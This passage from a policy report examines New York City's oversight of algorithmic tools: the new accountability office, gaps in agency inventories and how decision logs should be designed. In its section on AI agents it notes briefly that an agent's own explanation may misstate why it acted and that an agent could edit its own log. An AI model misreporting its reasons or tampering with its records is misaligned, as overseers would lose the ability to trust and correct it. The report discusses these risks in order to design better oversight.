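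The two audits are good evidence of which procedures the city had written down, but weaker evidence of harm. The children's agency's record-keeping suggests that an agency with no formal policy may still run a good tool. A written policy would mainly protect residents from less careful agencies.

### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

By then, the City Council had lost patience with voluntary rules. In *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025), it complained that OTI had produced "strategies without enforcement" and left agencies on their own, and that agencies had often been unable to deploy tools at all. A lack of clear requirements can explain both problems, because a careless agency can go ahead without them, while a cautious one can't tell when it has done enough to make a tool acceptable.

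On 25 November 2025 the council passed three bills, which it called the GUARD Act:

- Local Law 188 creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability.
- Local Law 193 requires basic standards for agencies that develop, buy, deploy or use AI affecting the public. The new office is to set them.
- Local Law 195 requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

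As first proposed, the office would have had less power. Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the bill in February 2024 to create an "office of algorithmic data integrity". Its director, appointed by the mayor, would have analysed tools that agencies provided, advised agencies, investigated complaints and made recommendations. The head of OTI, the city's technology department, would have set up the office in consultation with the commissioner of investigation, and so would have helped to create a body whose work included checking OTI's own tools.

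At a hearing that October, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argued that the office needed more than an advisory role. Gutiérrez agreed, and they discussed letting the office examine code and take corrective action against problematic tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion on the role of the office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024).

OTI opposed the bill as written. citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199 office of algorithmic data integrity* (2024) records OTI official Alex Foard telling the council that the bill "may unintentionally dismantle" OTI's work on risk assessment and its arrangements for the yearly list. Foard also said that the office would take over some of the investigation and enforcement that the city charter assigns to the Commission on Human Rights. Their work would overlap where a tool discriminates, but a program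 that cuts off people's benefits at random, without regard to race or sex, would be outside most discrimination law and still need fixing.

#### Whether the office can halt a tool

By the time the bill passed, 48 to 0, the office had gained a further power. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) summarises its duties under the final version:

1. Analyse the algorithmic tools that agencies use.
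2. Assess the risks of a tool's intended use before an agency deploys it.
3. Run a public platform for comments and questions about particular tools.
4. Set up a procedure for receiving complaints.
5. Conduct "corrective action" related to the city's use of a tool.
6. Report a summary of its assessments to the council and the mayor.

The summary does not specify what "corrective action" includes, so it is unclear whether the office can halt a tool. The term could cover an order to stop using a model, but it could equally mean making an agency retrain the model, correct its records or give staff better instructions.

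The bill's history somewhat supports the stronger meaning. The council added the term after a hearing about enforcement. It also described the office's job as to "audit, monitor, and regulate" agency tools, and an office that can only write reports cannot regulate them.

But the council also seems to have stepped back from an approval system. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024) describes an earlier version of the bill on the public list. That list would have covered AI tools "approved for use", named whoever approved each one and shown when the city discontinued it. The law that passed covers tools that the office has assessed, so an agency could still deploy a tool that the office had found dangerous.

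The office can clearly examine a tool and report on it, and it has some power to correct one. It remains unproven whether the office can halt a tool over an agency's objection. John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, raised a similar doubt in November 2025, when he asked whether the office would be part of "key decision making and approval processes", City & State reported. He also wanted the office to leave agencies room to test low-risk tools.

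The standards under Local Law 193 could matter more than the wording of Local Law 188. The New York City Council (2025) described them as compliance standards, and its technology committee called them mandatory and said they would cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. If one of them required an agency to compare a model's error rates across racial groups before using it, an agency that skipped the test would be breaking a rule made under the city charter. The agency's own lawyers might tell it to stop, without the office having to issue an order. Such a standard would constrain agencies much more than guidance that they should consider testing for bias.

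The council also said that Local Law 35 reporting would move to the new office. If that happens, OTI would lose the only power over agencies' AI that the council has written into law, but it would keep its control over hosting, which never depended on a law about algorithms.

#### An office that has missed its deadline

The law required the office to exist by June 2026, and OTI confirmed that date to the council in March. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. Over the summer City Hall said work on the office was moving ahead, but by the end of August it had not announced an opening or a work plan, according to City & State.

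Gutiérrez has been encouraged by her conversations with OTI's new head, Lisa Gelobter, who she said seems "genuinely excited about guardrails". Julie Menin, who sponsored the bill on standards, is now the council's speaker, so she is well placed to press for the office.

Six people could probably manage the assessments of new tools. In 2025, agencies began using 28 of the tools on that year's list, fewer than five per employee, and many were ordinary office programs that need little study. The same staff would find it much harder to review the other 58, answer complaints and write the standards. The office will have to set priorities, and it should put a model that ranks families for investigation ahead of a captioning program.

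Without the office, residents who believe a city tool has treated them unfairly can complain to the agency that uses it or, if they suspect discrimination, to the Commission on Human Rights. However, residents may not know when an agency has used a tool in their case.

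## How tools come to run without the technology office knowing

The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) may not know that an agency is running a tool, because it compiles its yearly list of algorithmic tools from agency reports. A tool appears on the list only if an agency recognises it as algorithmic and reports it. State auditors found in an August 2026 follow-up that agencies were still not clearly reporting their use of AI to OTI or the public, according to Smart Cities Dive.

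The 2024 list of 55 tools left out at least eight that were already in use, so it was at most 87 percent complete. Three of the eight belong to the Department of Youth and Community Development. One is the department's chatbot. The other two are ChatGPT, which its communications staff had used since April 2024, and OpusClip, a program that picks out promising moments from podcast videos, which they had used since June.

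Outsiders know about those three tools because the department eventually reported them, and most documented examples of hard-to-see tools are on the list for the same reason. These examples still show how a similar tool could go unnoticed at a less careful agency.

### Programs that the definition leaves out

OTI's guidance leaves out online forms that only apply fixed eligibility rules. Such a form could refuse a woman a childcare subsidy because she typed her monthly income into the box for weekly income. The program is fully autonomous, since no employee sees the application, but the agency has no duty to report it.

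Excluding programs that apply fixed rules makes sense because nearly every online form applies some rule, and listing them all would make the few programs that deserve attention hard to find. A lawyer can also check a fixed rule against the statute, which is much harder to do with a model trained on 800,000 cases. But programmers can make mistakes when they turn a statute into code, and each mistake affects everyone in the same position until somebody notices it.

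OTI also excludes dashboards of performance figures, even if an agency's leaders use them to move staff between parts of the city, but it would include a forecast that led to the same move.

Agencies differ on which tools to list. The health department lists its Immunization Calculation Engine, which compares a patient's vaccination history with a schedule recommended by a federal advisory committee. NYC Public Schools lists a program that averages evaluators' marks for teachers, using weights that collective bargaining ultimately determines. Both closely resemble the excluded form, since people chose the rules and the software applies them. Under a stricter reading, the agencies could have left both out in good faith, and nobody at OTI would have had a reason to ask about them.

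### Agencies that judge their own tools

At a City Council hearing in October 2024, Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked OTI official Alex Foard how the office made sure that agencies disclosed everything. According to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), OTI meets with agencies over several months to explain the law, and agencies certify that they have complied when they submit their reports. OTI then has until 31 March to collate and review the material, and it sometimes asks an agency to clarify an entry.

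Gutiérrez asked whether OTI could do more to establish that the reports were accurate. Foard replied that the law makes agencies responsible for identifying their tools, and said, "we accept that certification".

Earlier in the hearing, Foard had cited the same process as an example of OTI's oversight. In citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 compliance and OTI's role in overseeing reporting* (2024), Foard says that OTI starts the process each year, tracks the deadlines and gets every agency to finish. The two answers are consistent, because OTI checks that each agency has replied but leaves the agency responsible for the reply's accuracy.

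An official can honestly certify a report that is wrong. Suppose she writes to 40 unit heads to ask about algorithmic tools, and 31 reply. One of the nine who don't reply uses a model to rank landlords for inspection. One of the 31 also uses a model but answers no, because he thinks of it as a formula an intern once wrote. She reports what she has heard, which leaves out both models, and OTI has no way to tell that her report is incomplete.

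The Department of Education failed to report Teach to One 360, a lesson-planning program. The state auditors who found the omission also warned that tools in a pilot phase could escape disclosure, City & State reported. That gap seems to have narrowed, since the 2025 list includes the Department of Correction's six trials of a handheld translator and OTI's own summer trial of Microsoft Copilot.

Gutiérrez was more worried about the Department of Buildings, which had reported no tools for 2023, and she asked OTI to follow up. Foard agreed to have further conversations. The department reported no tools for 2025 either. OTI may have asked and received a good answer, but the list doesn't include reasons when an agency reports no tools.

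### Software that leaves no invoice

Employees can use free online tools without a purchase, so the city loses a natural chance to ask questions about them. Two mayoral offices make graphics with the free version of Canva, a design program with AI features, and neither has a contract with the company. The youth department describes the ChatGPT it uses as freely available, and the Department of Environmental Protection used a free version of Google's Gemini for part of an app icon.

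Although none of these uses sounds dangerous, the youth department also reports that identifying information may go into its ChatGPT prompts. The city could write limits on the supplier's use of such information into the contract for a paid product, but an employee using a free one has probably just accepted the company's standard terms.

Purchasing records would be a poor substitute for OTI's list. Agencies name no vendor for 26 of the 86 tools. Most of those 26 are models that the agencies' own analysts built or scientific software that anyone can download. Agencies got about a dozen more tools for free, including several from a company or university. A search of the city's purchases could therefore miss more than 40 percent of the tools that agencies reported, and it may well miss a larger share of the unreported ones.

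Software can also gain AI features after an agency has bought it. The Campaign Finance Board uses Adobe's design programs, which now include a feature that generates colour schemes and applies them to artwork. Microsoft Teams and Webex, both used for online meetings, have built-in AI transcription. An agency that reviewed one of these products when it signed the contract may never have reviewed the AI feature, which arrived later in an update.

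Of the 58 participating agencies, only one mayoral office reported transcription on Teams and only one reported it on Webex. Other agencies have probably switched it on too. Some may have used it only for internal meetings, which would probably not meet the law's test of a material effect on the public. Others may not have thought of a button in a meeting program as an algorithmic tool.

OTI can prevent this in the systems it hosts by leaving a new feature off, as it did with Copilot Chat. It would have to notice each new feature first, and suppliers add them often.

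### Tools that belong to somebody else

Gainwell, a company under contract with New York State's Office of the Medicaid Inspector General, supplies the model that sorts injured people's Medicaid treatments for the city's Department of Social Services. Because the city did not buy the model, it would not appear in the city's contract records, even though Gainwell trained it on decisions that the department's staff had made by hand.

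The state contract also complicates control. If the model wrongly marked a broken wrist from 2019 as part of a 2023 car accident, the department's reviewer could correct that case, but changing the model itself would require the cooperation of the state office and its supplier, both of which the department meets with regularly.

OTI itself provides a much smaller example. Its data-analytics office holds online events with BetaNYC, a civic-technology non-profit, and Zoom captioned 45 of them during Open Data Week 2025. BetaNYC owns the Zoom account and has access to the transcripts. OTI reported the captions anyway, but an office that checked only its own accounts and licences would have missed them.

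#### Contractors

The Department of Buildings' zero makes more sense given that the department does not consider its private facade inspectors' use of AI its responsibility. As a result, according to City & State, it does not know which AI tools the inspectors use and keeps no records of them.

When Gutiérrez asked why the facade software was not on OTI's list, Foard could not speak to the department's decision. Inspectors can use different software, so there may be no single tool to list, and Local Law 35 covers tools that an agency uses. The department could reasonably say that it uses an inspector's report and has no part in how the inspector writes it. That reading may be legally sound, but it leaves the city not knowing how many facades an AI program has helped to pass, which it could learn by adding one question to the inspector's report.

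#### Two agencies and one model

The Department of Housing Preservation and Development built a model that estimates where landlords are likely to harass their tenants. It draws on building violations, 311 complaints, eviction filings and buildings' finances. Several linear regressions produce scores from 0 to 100 for construction, eviction, financial distress and physical distress, along with an overall score. Since October 2025 the Mayor's Public Engagement Unit has used the results to choose the buildings where it knocks on doors to offer tenants help.

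The model appears under the Department of Social Services, which reports the engagement unit's tools. The housing department reported no tools. That may be correct, because the engagement unit, not the housing department, uses the scores. But the unit and the housing department work together on the outreach, and the unit also looks for buildings that could benefit from the housing department's own tenant-organising program.

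A tenant who wanted to know why nobody had visited her building would probably look under housing and find nothing, even though the model was on the list. In other cases where one agency builds a model for another, each could assume that the other had reported it. OTI could reduce that risk by asking agencies which models they have built for others, as well as which they use.

### What agencies withhold, and what the police disclose

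The list omits important details about some tools. The Department of Environmental Protection does not name the supplier of its AI cybersecurity tool, saying the name could help attackers. The Fire Department and the Department of Investigation do not name the suppliers of their facial recognition software, citing confidentiality agreements.

Security is a stronger reason than a confidentiality agreement for withholding a supplier's name, because an attacker who knows which product guards a network can study that product's weaknesses. A confidentiality agreement shows only that the agency promised to keep a secret. The New York Police Department names DataWorks as the supplier of its facial recognition software, so the technology does not seem to require secrecy. The Fire Department does not name its supplier, so a defence lawyer whose client was identified by the department's software can't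 easily look for published tests of that software's accuracy.

OTI may still know a supplier's name that is withheld from the public. The larger gap would be a tool that an agency leaves out altogether because disclosing it could endanger public safety or an investigation, as Local Law 35 allows. OTI doesn't publish how many tools are left out this way. It could publish the number without naming the tools, and readers would then know whether an agency with a short entry uses little AI or has left many tools out.

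The NYPD lists three tools: facial recognition, the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, and Patternizr, which compares reports of burglaries, robberies and thefts to find crimes that may belong to one pattern. A separate city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, also requires the department to publish an impact and use policy for each of its surveillance technologies.

For facial recognition, OTI's list gives the supplier, the starting date of October 2011 and the label "informative", but it omits three limits described in the NYPD's policy of February 2026. According to the policy, the department does not run facial recognition on live video, its drones and body cameras cannot do so, and its photo collection leaves out pictures from sealed arrests.

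Subtracting three from the number of surveillance policies would not give the number of missing AI tools, however, because some surveillance technology, such as a camera that only records, fails Local Law 35's test of data analysis. A fair comparison would apply the three tests to the technology in each policy. Licence plate readers would be a good place to start, because the police entries include none, even though OTI's own guidance uses a plate-reading system to illustrate a type of algorithm and the Department of Environmental Protection reports using roadside cameras to try to read plates.

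The POST Act covers only the police. A bill before the City Council, Introduction 690 of 2026, would require reporting on surveillance technology used for law enforcement by "certain agencies", according to intro.nyc's *Gale A. Brewer*. If those agencies include the Fire Department and the Department of Investigation, the public could learn more about their facial recognition software, whose suppliers' names they now withhold.

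#### OTI before the council

Twice, OTI could tell council members little about facial recognition elsewhere in the city. In June 2024, Council Member Robert Holden asked how the police used it. OTI's Chantal Senatus said that the office reviews the use of biometric recognition technology (which identifies people by physical features such as faces or fingerprints), but that his question was one for the police. Citymeetings.nyc recorded the exchange in *How accurate and regulated is facial recognition technology within New York City* (2024).

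The council's Committee on Technology returned to the subject on 2 March 2026, when it held an "Oversight Hearing on Facial Recognition Technology and the Collection of Biometric Data" (Kamran 2026, *Testimony of Talia Kamran*). Kamran spoke for Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defence office. Lawmakers wanted to restrict private companies' use of the technology, but the hearing also covered the city's own use.

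Biometric Update's *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance* reported that OTI's representatives acknowledged the city has no comprehensive inventory of the biometric data its agencies collect. Foard said OTI tracks only certain technologies that agencies report under Local Law 35.

That answer fairly described OTI's job under the law. The council was asking about data, but OTI's only citywide list covers algorithms. A system that stored fingerprints of a building's visitors and compared them using fixed rules might never appear on that list. The reporting form asks whether a tool handles identifying information, but it has no separate category for faces, fingerprints or voices.

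The hearing is also good evidence that a central technology office can run a city's networks without knowing what every application on them is for. OTI hosts many agencies' systems and houses the city's privacy office, but it could not say which agencies collect biometric data.

### Why agencies report so little

New York State's first AI inventory suggests that the state has the same problem as the city. *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (New York Focus, 2026) found that only 13 of about 100 state agencies reported any AI, for a total of 19 programs. The reporters compared the inventory with contract records and agencies' own publicity and found omissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The state's homeland security agency listed Dataminr, a program that monitors for threats, but the State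 Police, which had contracted for the same product, did not appear in the inventory.

Some tools may be missing from the state's list because the rules allow it. The state left out tools for purely internal work and let agencies ask it to withhold others for privacy or safety. Dru Rai, who directs the state's technology office, told lawmakers he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be", but he did not know whether withheld submissions were the reason. The State Police said they use Dataminr only for notifications and not in criminal investigations. That use might not count under a narrow definition of AI that affects the public, but an alert that sends an officer somewhere may well affect the people the officer meets.

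Others had a jurisdictional reason. The state's criminal justice agency pays for local police technology, including gunshot detectors, but does not track the AI that grant recipients use. It said the state's technology office had determined that the agency's own products did not meet the definition. Onondaga County's social services department had told a state agency about its chatbot but did not take part in the inventory. It plans to join the next round.

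Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, put much of the blame on the definition. She told New York Focus that software for prioritising permit applications or flagging cases for investigation may seem like routine internal work, and that agencies could disagree about whether it counts. New York City's guidance is clearer on this point because it includes worked examples, one of which shows that an agency must report a model that chooses neighbourhoods for mobile services.

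Agencies also have an incentive to read a definition narrowly. The Administration for Children's Services lists six tools, and its openness helped journalists and advocates criticise the model that ranks families. An agency that reports nothing gives critics less information and risks no penalty. No agency has given this as its reason for omitting a tool, and most omissions probably happen because officials are busy or unsure. But the incentive would make an unsure official more likely to leave a tool out.

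### Estimating what is missing

New York Focus's method proves that an inventory is incomplete but does not show how much is missing. Comparing two lists compiled in different ways can give a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

For AI tools, the formula is:

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

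N is the total number of tools, n1 the number on the first list, n2 the number on the second, and m the number on both. If the second list is a fair sample of all the tools, the share of its tools that are also on the first list should be about the same as the share of all tools that are on the first list. So m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, which rearranges to N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose an auditor goes through the city's payment records and finds 40 tools that pass Local Law 35's three tests. Twenty of them are among the 86 on OTI's list. Half of the auditor's tools are on OTI's list, so that list probably contains about half of all the tools:

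86 × 40 / 20 = 172

The two lists together name 106 different tools, because 20 of the 126 entries are duplicates. About 66 of the 172 tools would then be on neither list. The 40 and the 20 are invented, so the total of 172 is an illustration, not an estimate for New York.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. If the auditor had matched 16 tools, the estimate would be 215, and with 25 matches it would be 138. Matching is also difficult, because a payment for "Microsoft licences" may or may not correspond to an entry called "AI Transcription on Teams". Every match the auditor misses raises the estimate. The auditor also has to remove products that fail the three tests. If 10 of the 40 failed and none of those 10 was on OTI's list, the estimate would fall to 129.

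#### When both lists miss the same tools

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a tool no more or less likely to be on the other, which is probably untrue of city AI. Both the auditor and OTI have a good chance of hearing about a program that an agency bought, because it has a contract, an invoice and a manager who remembers approving it. A free chatbot that one employee uses has none of these, so both are more likely to miss it.

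The following invented city has 280 tools, but an auditor would get exactly the same numbers from it as before.

| | Bought tools | Free and in-house tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| On OTI's list | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| In payment records | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The formula again gives 172 tools, which is 108 too low. OTI's list includes half of the bought tools but only a fifth of the free and in-house ones, or 31 percent of the total. All the overlap comes from bought tools, so the auditor would conclude that OTI knew of half of all the tools.

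The formula can work even if the second list leaves out some kinds of tool. If OTI had listed half of the free and in-house tools as well, or 36 of the 72, the formula would have given the correct total of 172, even though the payment records showed none of the 72. The estimate in the table is too low because both lists include the smallest share of the same group, the free and in-house tools.

The estimate can also be too high. If agencies tended to leave surveillance tools off OTI's list, and the auditor used police surveillance policies as the second list, unusually few tools would appear on both, which would inflate the estimate. For a city as a whole, an underestimate is more likely, because a free tool that nobody thinks of as AI is hard to find by any method.

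An auditor can partly correct for this by estimating each group separately. For the bought tools in the table, 50 × 40 / 20 gives 100, which is right. Payment records can't provide an estimate for the other 180, because there is no overlap. The auditor would need another source for those, such as an anonymous survey asking employees which programs they had used at work in the past month. Some employees, like their agencies, would still forget the transcription button in their meeting software.

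## What a decision log must record

Even a complete inventory would show only which tools a city uses. To find out who decided a particular case, an investigator needs a decision log, which records for each case the tool's output, what the employee did and what happened next. The agency has to start the log before anyone complains, because nobody can work out a year later how long a reviewer looked at a screen.

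### The fields

Ten fields would be enough for most tools that produce one output per case.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | Links the entry to the agency's file on the same person, vehicle or building |
| Times | Show whether the employee decided before or after the output took effect |
| Tool version | Identifies the cases to recheck if one version turns out to be faulty |
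| Inputs | Let someone rerun the case or find a wrong fact in it |
| Output | Preserves what the tool proposed before anyone edited it |
| What the reviewer saw | Shows whether the reviewer had evidence besides the output, and which came first |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Show whether a person agreed with the output, changed it or rejected it, and why |
| Time spent | Shows whether the reviewer could have taken in the evidence |
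| Action taken | Records what the agency did to the resident, which may differ from what the reviewer decided |
| Later appeal | Shows whether the decision survived a challenge |

The output field can easily become inaccurate if the software saves staff changes over the tool's original output. Suppose a tool scores a resident's need at 80 and a case manager changes it to 60. If the software replaces the 80 with the 60, and does the same with every change, the log will look as if case managers accepted every score the tool produced.

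A log should also record what employees tried to do. Otherwise, a case in which a Homebase worker wanted to override the points but had no overrides left looks the same as one in which the worker agreed with them.

The log should also include cases the tool did not select. If the Administration for Children's Services logged only the investigations that get an extra review, nobody could look up a family that ranked just below the cutoff and later came to harm.

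### A noise camera's case from start to finish

New York's noise cameras are a good example because the software makes two separate judgements before an employee makes a third. The cameras exist because vehicle noise is so brief that inspectors on the street could ticket only a small percentage of offenders, according to the New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *Noise Code*. A case goes through these steps:

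1. Microphones detect a loud noise. I Love the Upper West Side's *Noise Cameras to Be Installed on Upper West Side* gives the trigger as at least 85 decibels from a source at least 50 feet away.
2. A wide-angle camera marks the apparent source with a red dot, and another camera photographs the licence plate.
3. Software classifies the noise as a muffler, a horn or something else, and tries to read the plate.
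4. Staff review the recording and decide whether to issue a summons.
5. The vehicle's owner can contest the summons at the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings, a city tribunal.

FOX 5 New York's *Upper West Side ‘noise cameras’ take on noisy motorists; hefty fines possible* reported fines of $800 for a first offence and $2,500 for a third. Mistakes are expensive, and the system can make them before any employee is involved. Beth DeFalco, a department official, wrote to a council member that one camera in the pilot had picked up trucks on a nearby highway.

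Here is one row of a possible log, turned on its side to fit the page. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | NC-004417 |
| Times | Noise on Saturday 14 June 2025 at 22:41:07; review on Monday 16 June at 09:14:02 |
| Tool version | Sound classifier 2.3; plate reader 1.8; camera last calibrated on 3 March 2025 |
| Inputs | 12-second recording with a peak of 91 decibels; two photographs of the plate |
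| Output | Noise: muffler. Plate: KLM 4820 |
| What the reviewer saw | The recording, both photographs and both outputs, all at once |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Inspector 5 accepted "muffler" and changed the plate to KLM 4620, because the second photograph shows a 6 |
| Time spent | 48 seconds |
| Action taken | Summons to the registered owner of KLM 4620, with a penalty of $800 |
| Later appeal | Hearing on 16 September 2025: in violation. No appeal |

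The inspector agreed with one output and overrode the other, but a log with a single box for "agreed" or "disagreed" could record only one of those decisions. If the inspector had approved both outputs, the summons would have gone to the owner of a different car.

The city began its noise camera pilot in June 2021, but the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) lists the software's first use as January 2025. The department may have added the automatic analysis later, or it may have reported the start date of the permanent program and ignored the pilot. If each log entry included the software's version number, anyone could tell which summonses had relied on the classifier.

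The city already has to keep part of this row. The New York City Council's *Local Law 7 of 2024* (2024) requires the evidence to include a date- and time-stamped image of the plate, which the owner can inspect before the hearing. Each camera needs a yearly calibration check, and the department must keep the certificate until every case from that year is over. An owner can also defend a case by showing that the device was malfunctioning, but a working camera can still put the red dot on the wrong car. The law does not require the department to record what the software concluded, who reviewed it or how long the review took.

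#### What the published totals leave out

The law requires yearly totals. The New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *2025 Annual Report for Noise Camera Enforcement Program* lists 15,994 recorded events and 1,691 summonses. About 89 percent of events ended without a summons, but the totals don't show who or what ruled them out. If inspectors listened to those recordings and rejected them, people are making most of the decisions. If the software classified them as "other" and nobody reviewed them, the software is making most of the decisions, though only in the drivers' favour.

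The share of events that led to a summons also varied widely between sites. It was 21 percent at a camera on East 36th Street in Manhattan and 1 percent at one on Tillary Street in Brooklyn. At a site on Third Avenue in Brooklyn, all 32 events in the first five days of January led to a summons. The Tillary Street camera may have been picking up distant traffic or photographing plates badly. An afternoon spent reading the inspectors' reasons for rejecting events would probably explain the low rate there.

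Appeals are a weaker check on the cameras than they seem. The department points out that the tribunal dismissed only 20 of the summonses, or 1.2 percent. But owners defaulted on 965, more than half, so nobody tested the evidence in those cases. The tribunal found a violation in another 214. Among those 214 and the 20 dismissals, the dismissal rate is 8.5 percent. Even that rate covers only owners who chose to fight, and they probably had better cases than the rest.

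An outcome can also change more than once. In a case about an idling bus, *DEP v. NJ Transit Corp* (2026), a hearing officer dismissed the charges in February and an appeals board reversed the decision in April. A log should therefore record each new outcome below the last one and keep the earlier entries unchanged.

### Override rates and review times

With a few months of entries, an agency can calculate how often its reviewers depart from the tool:

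override rate = cases in which the reviewer departed from the output / cases the reviewer decided

In an invented example, the noise software proposes a summons in 1,000 cases. Inspectors issue 980 and reject 20, so the override rate is 20 / 1,000, or 2 percent. The log also records the time they spent on each case.

| Time spent | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or less | 120 | 120 |
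| 11 to 30 seconds | 310 | 430 |
| 31 to 60 seconds | 270 | 700 |
| 61 to 120 seconds | 200 | 900 |
| More than 120 seconds | 100 | 1,000 |

When the 1,000 times are sorted, the median is halfway between the 500th and the 501st. Both fall about a quarter of the way through the third band, so the median is roughly 38 seconds. The actual log would give the exact figure. The median is a better summary than the average here because a single case left open during an inspector's hour-long lunch adds 3.6 seconds to the average and almost nothing to the median.

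Very different offices can have a low override rate. In the first office below, the tool is accurate and the inspectors are careful. In the second, the tool is poor and the inspectors approve every summons the form allows. The form blocks a summons only when the plate field is blank, which happens 20 times.

| In 1,000 cases | Accurate tool, careful inspectors | Poor tool, inspectors who approve everything |
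|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals by the tool | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong proposals that inspectors reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong summonses | 0 | 130 |

The override rate alone does not distinguish these offices, even though one of them sends out 130 wrong summonses. The log's other fields help to tell them apart. In the second office, the reason recorded for every override is a blank plate, which is suspicious because careful inspectors would also find some misread plates and misplaced red dots.

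Review times also help, mainly by showing which reviews were too short. If every recording lasts 12 seconds, the inspectors in the earlier table decided at least 120 cases before they could have heard the whole recording. Some of those may have been quick and proper rejections, but there were only 20 rejections, so at least 100 were approvals. A long review is much weaker evidence that the inspector listened, because they may have been answering an email. To estimate how many approvals were wrong, somebody has to recheck a sample of them.

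### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent's case can't fit in one row. The rent-assistance agent described earlier, which judged a payslip illegible and ended by drafting a refusal, might leave these entries behind it:

| Step | Started by | What the agent did | Permission it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 12 | Opened the application | Read case files | Completed |
| 2 | Step 1 | Opened the payslip | Read documents | Failed: the file did not load |
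| 3 | Step 2 | Asked the applicant for another payslip | Send email | Sent to an address from 2023 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Started a ten-day deadline | Change deadlines | Completed |
| 5 | Step 4 | Drafted a refusal | Write drafts | Waiting for approval |

With all five entries, the employee who has to approve the draft can trace the refusal to a file that didn't load and an email that probably never arrived.

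The "started by" column links each step to the one that called it. Without this link, the log would only list actions in order of time, and it would be hard to tell which belonged to which application when an agent was handling several at once. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this link, along with identifiers for the whole job and for each step. It also identifies both agents when one gives work to another, lists the permissions in force and records whether the task was completed, failed or rejected.

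A decision log needs a separate field for permissions because agents can pass them to other agents. If a housing agency's agent asks a second agent to look up a woman's income, the second agent may be acting on authority that an employee gave to the first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the chain of delegation as it stood at each call, along with the instruction that started the work. A log with only the final permission would show that the lookup was allowed, but not which employee had allowed it.

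*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's permissions or its reasoning. Inputs and outputs are easy to capture as they pass through the software, but developers have to deliberately add permissions and reasoning to the log.

#### The agent's own explanation

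The rent agent might add a note to its draft: "Refused because the payslip was illegible and the applicant did not reply." The note is plausible and matches the finished file, but according to step 2 the agent never read the payslip. A language model writes such a note as it writes any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, so the stated reason may not be the one that drove the action.

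Developers should still keep these accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for them to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how the information it looked up influenced that reasoning. A rejected plan to try the payslip again would be a useful lead for an investigator. But the log should store the account in a separate field, labelled as the agent's explanation, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of events.

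Other programs infer an agent's reasons afterwards. One, Watson, reconstructs the likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues note that this takes the result further from what anyone observed. An agency could use the reconstruction to decide which cases to examine, but it would be poor evidence in a tenant's appeal.

#### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own log. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. One solution is to record the agent's requests at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the systems it uses. The gateway records the email and the deadline even if the agent's own software fails to report them, but little about why the agent acted. Few of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed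 combine a gateway record with one from inside the agent.

A gateway would suit a central technology office like OTI, which could use it to record what agents do on the systems it hosts without relying on each agency to write a good log. The gateway would not record agents that run on an agency's own server.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the article requires records that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and watch how it operates, but it doesn't specify which fields to record.

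The European Commission's *Article 12* is far more specific about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a photo collection. The log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Similar records in New York could have shown Trevis Williams's lawyers which photographs the second police unit had searched.

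For other high-risk systems, a supplier might therefore comply with a log that never mentions the reviewer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such a log would not satisfy the article, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles and weak oversight rather than from a single bad output. It proposes logging each point where a person checked the system and who owned the final decision. No court ruling supports this interpretation, but a log without those two fields can't show who decided.

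The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months could easily be too short. New York's environmental department notes that the tribunal may not decide a noise summons in the year the department issues it, and an owner can't use a log that the city has already deleted. The duty also covers only logs under the organisation's control, which may exclude those that a supplier keeps on its own servers.

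None of this applies yet to the systems a city is most likely to use. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. These systems include those used in education, employment and law enforcement.

The technical standards are late as well. Smith (2026) wrote in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, nor its European companion was final. The draft lists human oversight among the events that should trigger a log entry, and its published summary describes this as manual interventions and audits. If ordinary approvals did not trigger entries, the log would record overrides but not the total number of cases reviewed, so the city could not calculate an override rate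 from it.

#### New York's records laws

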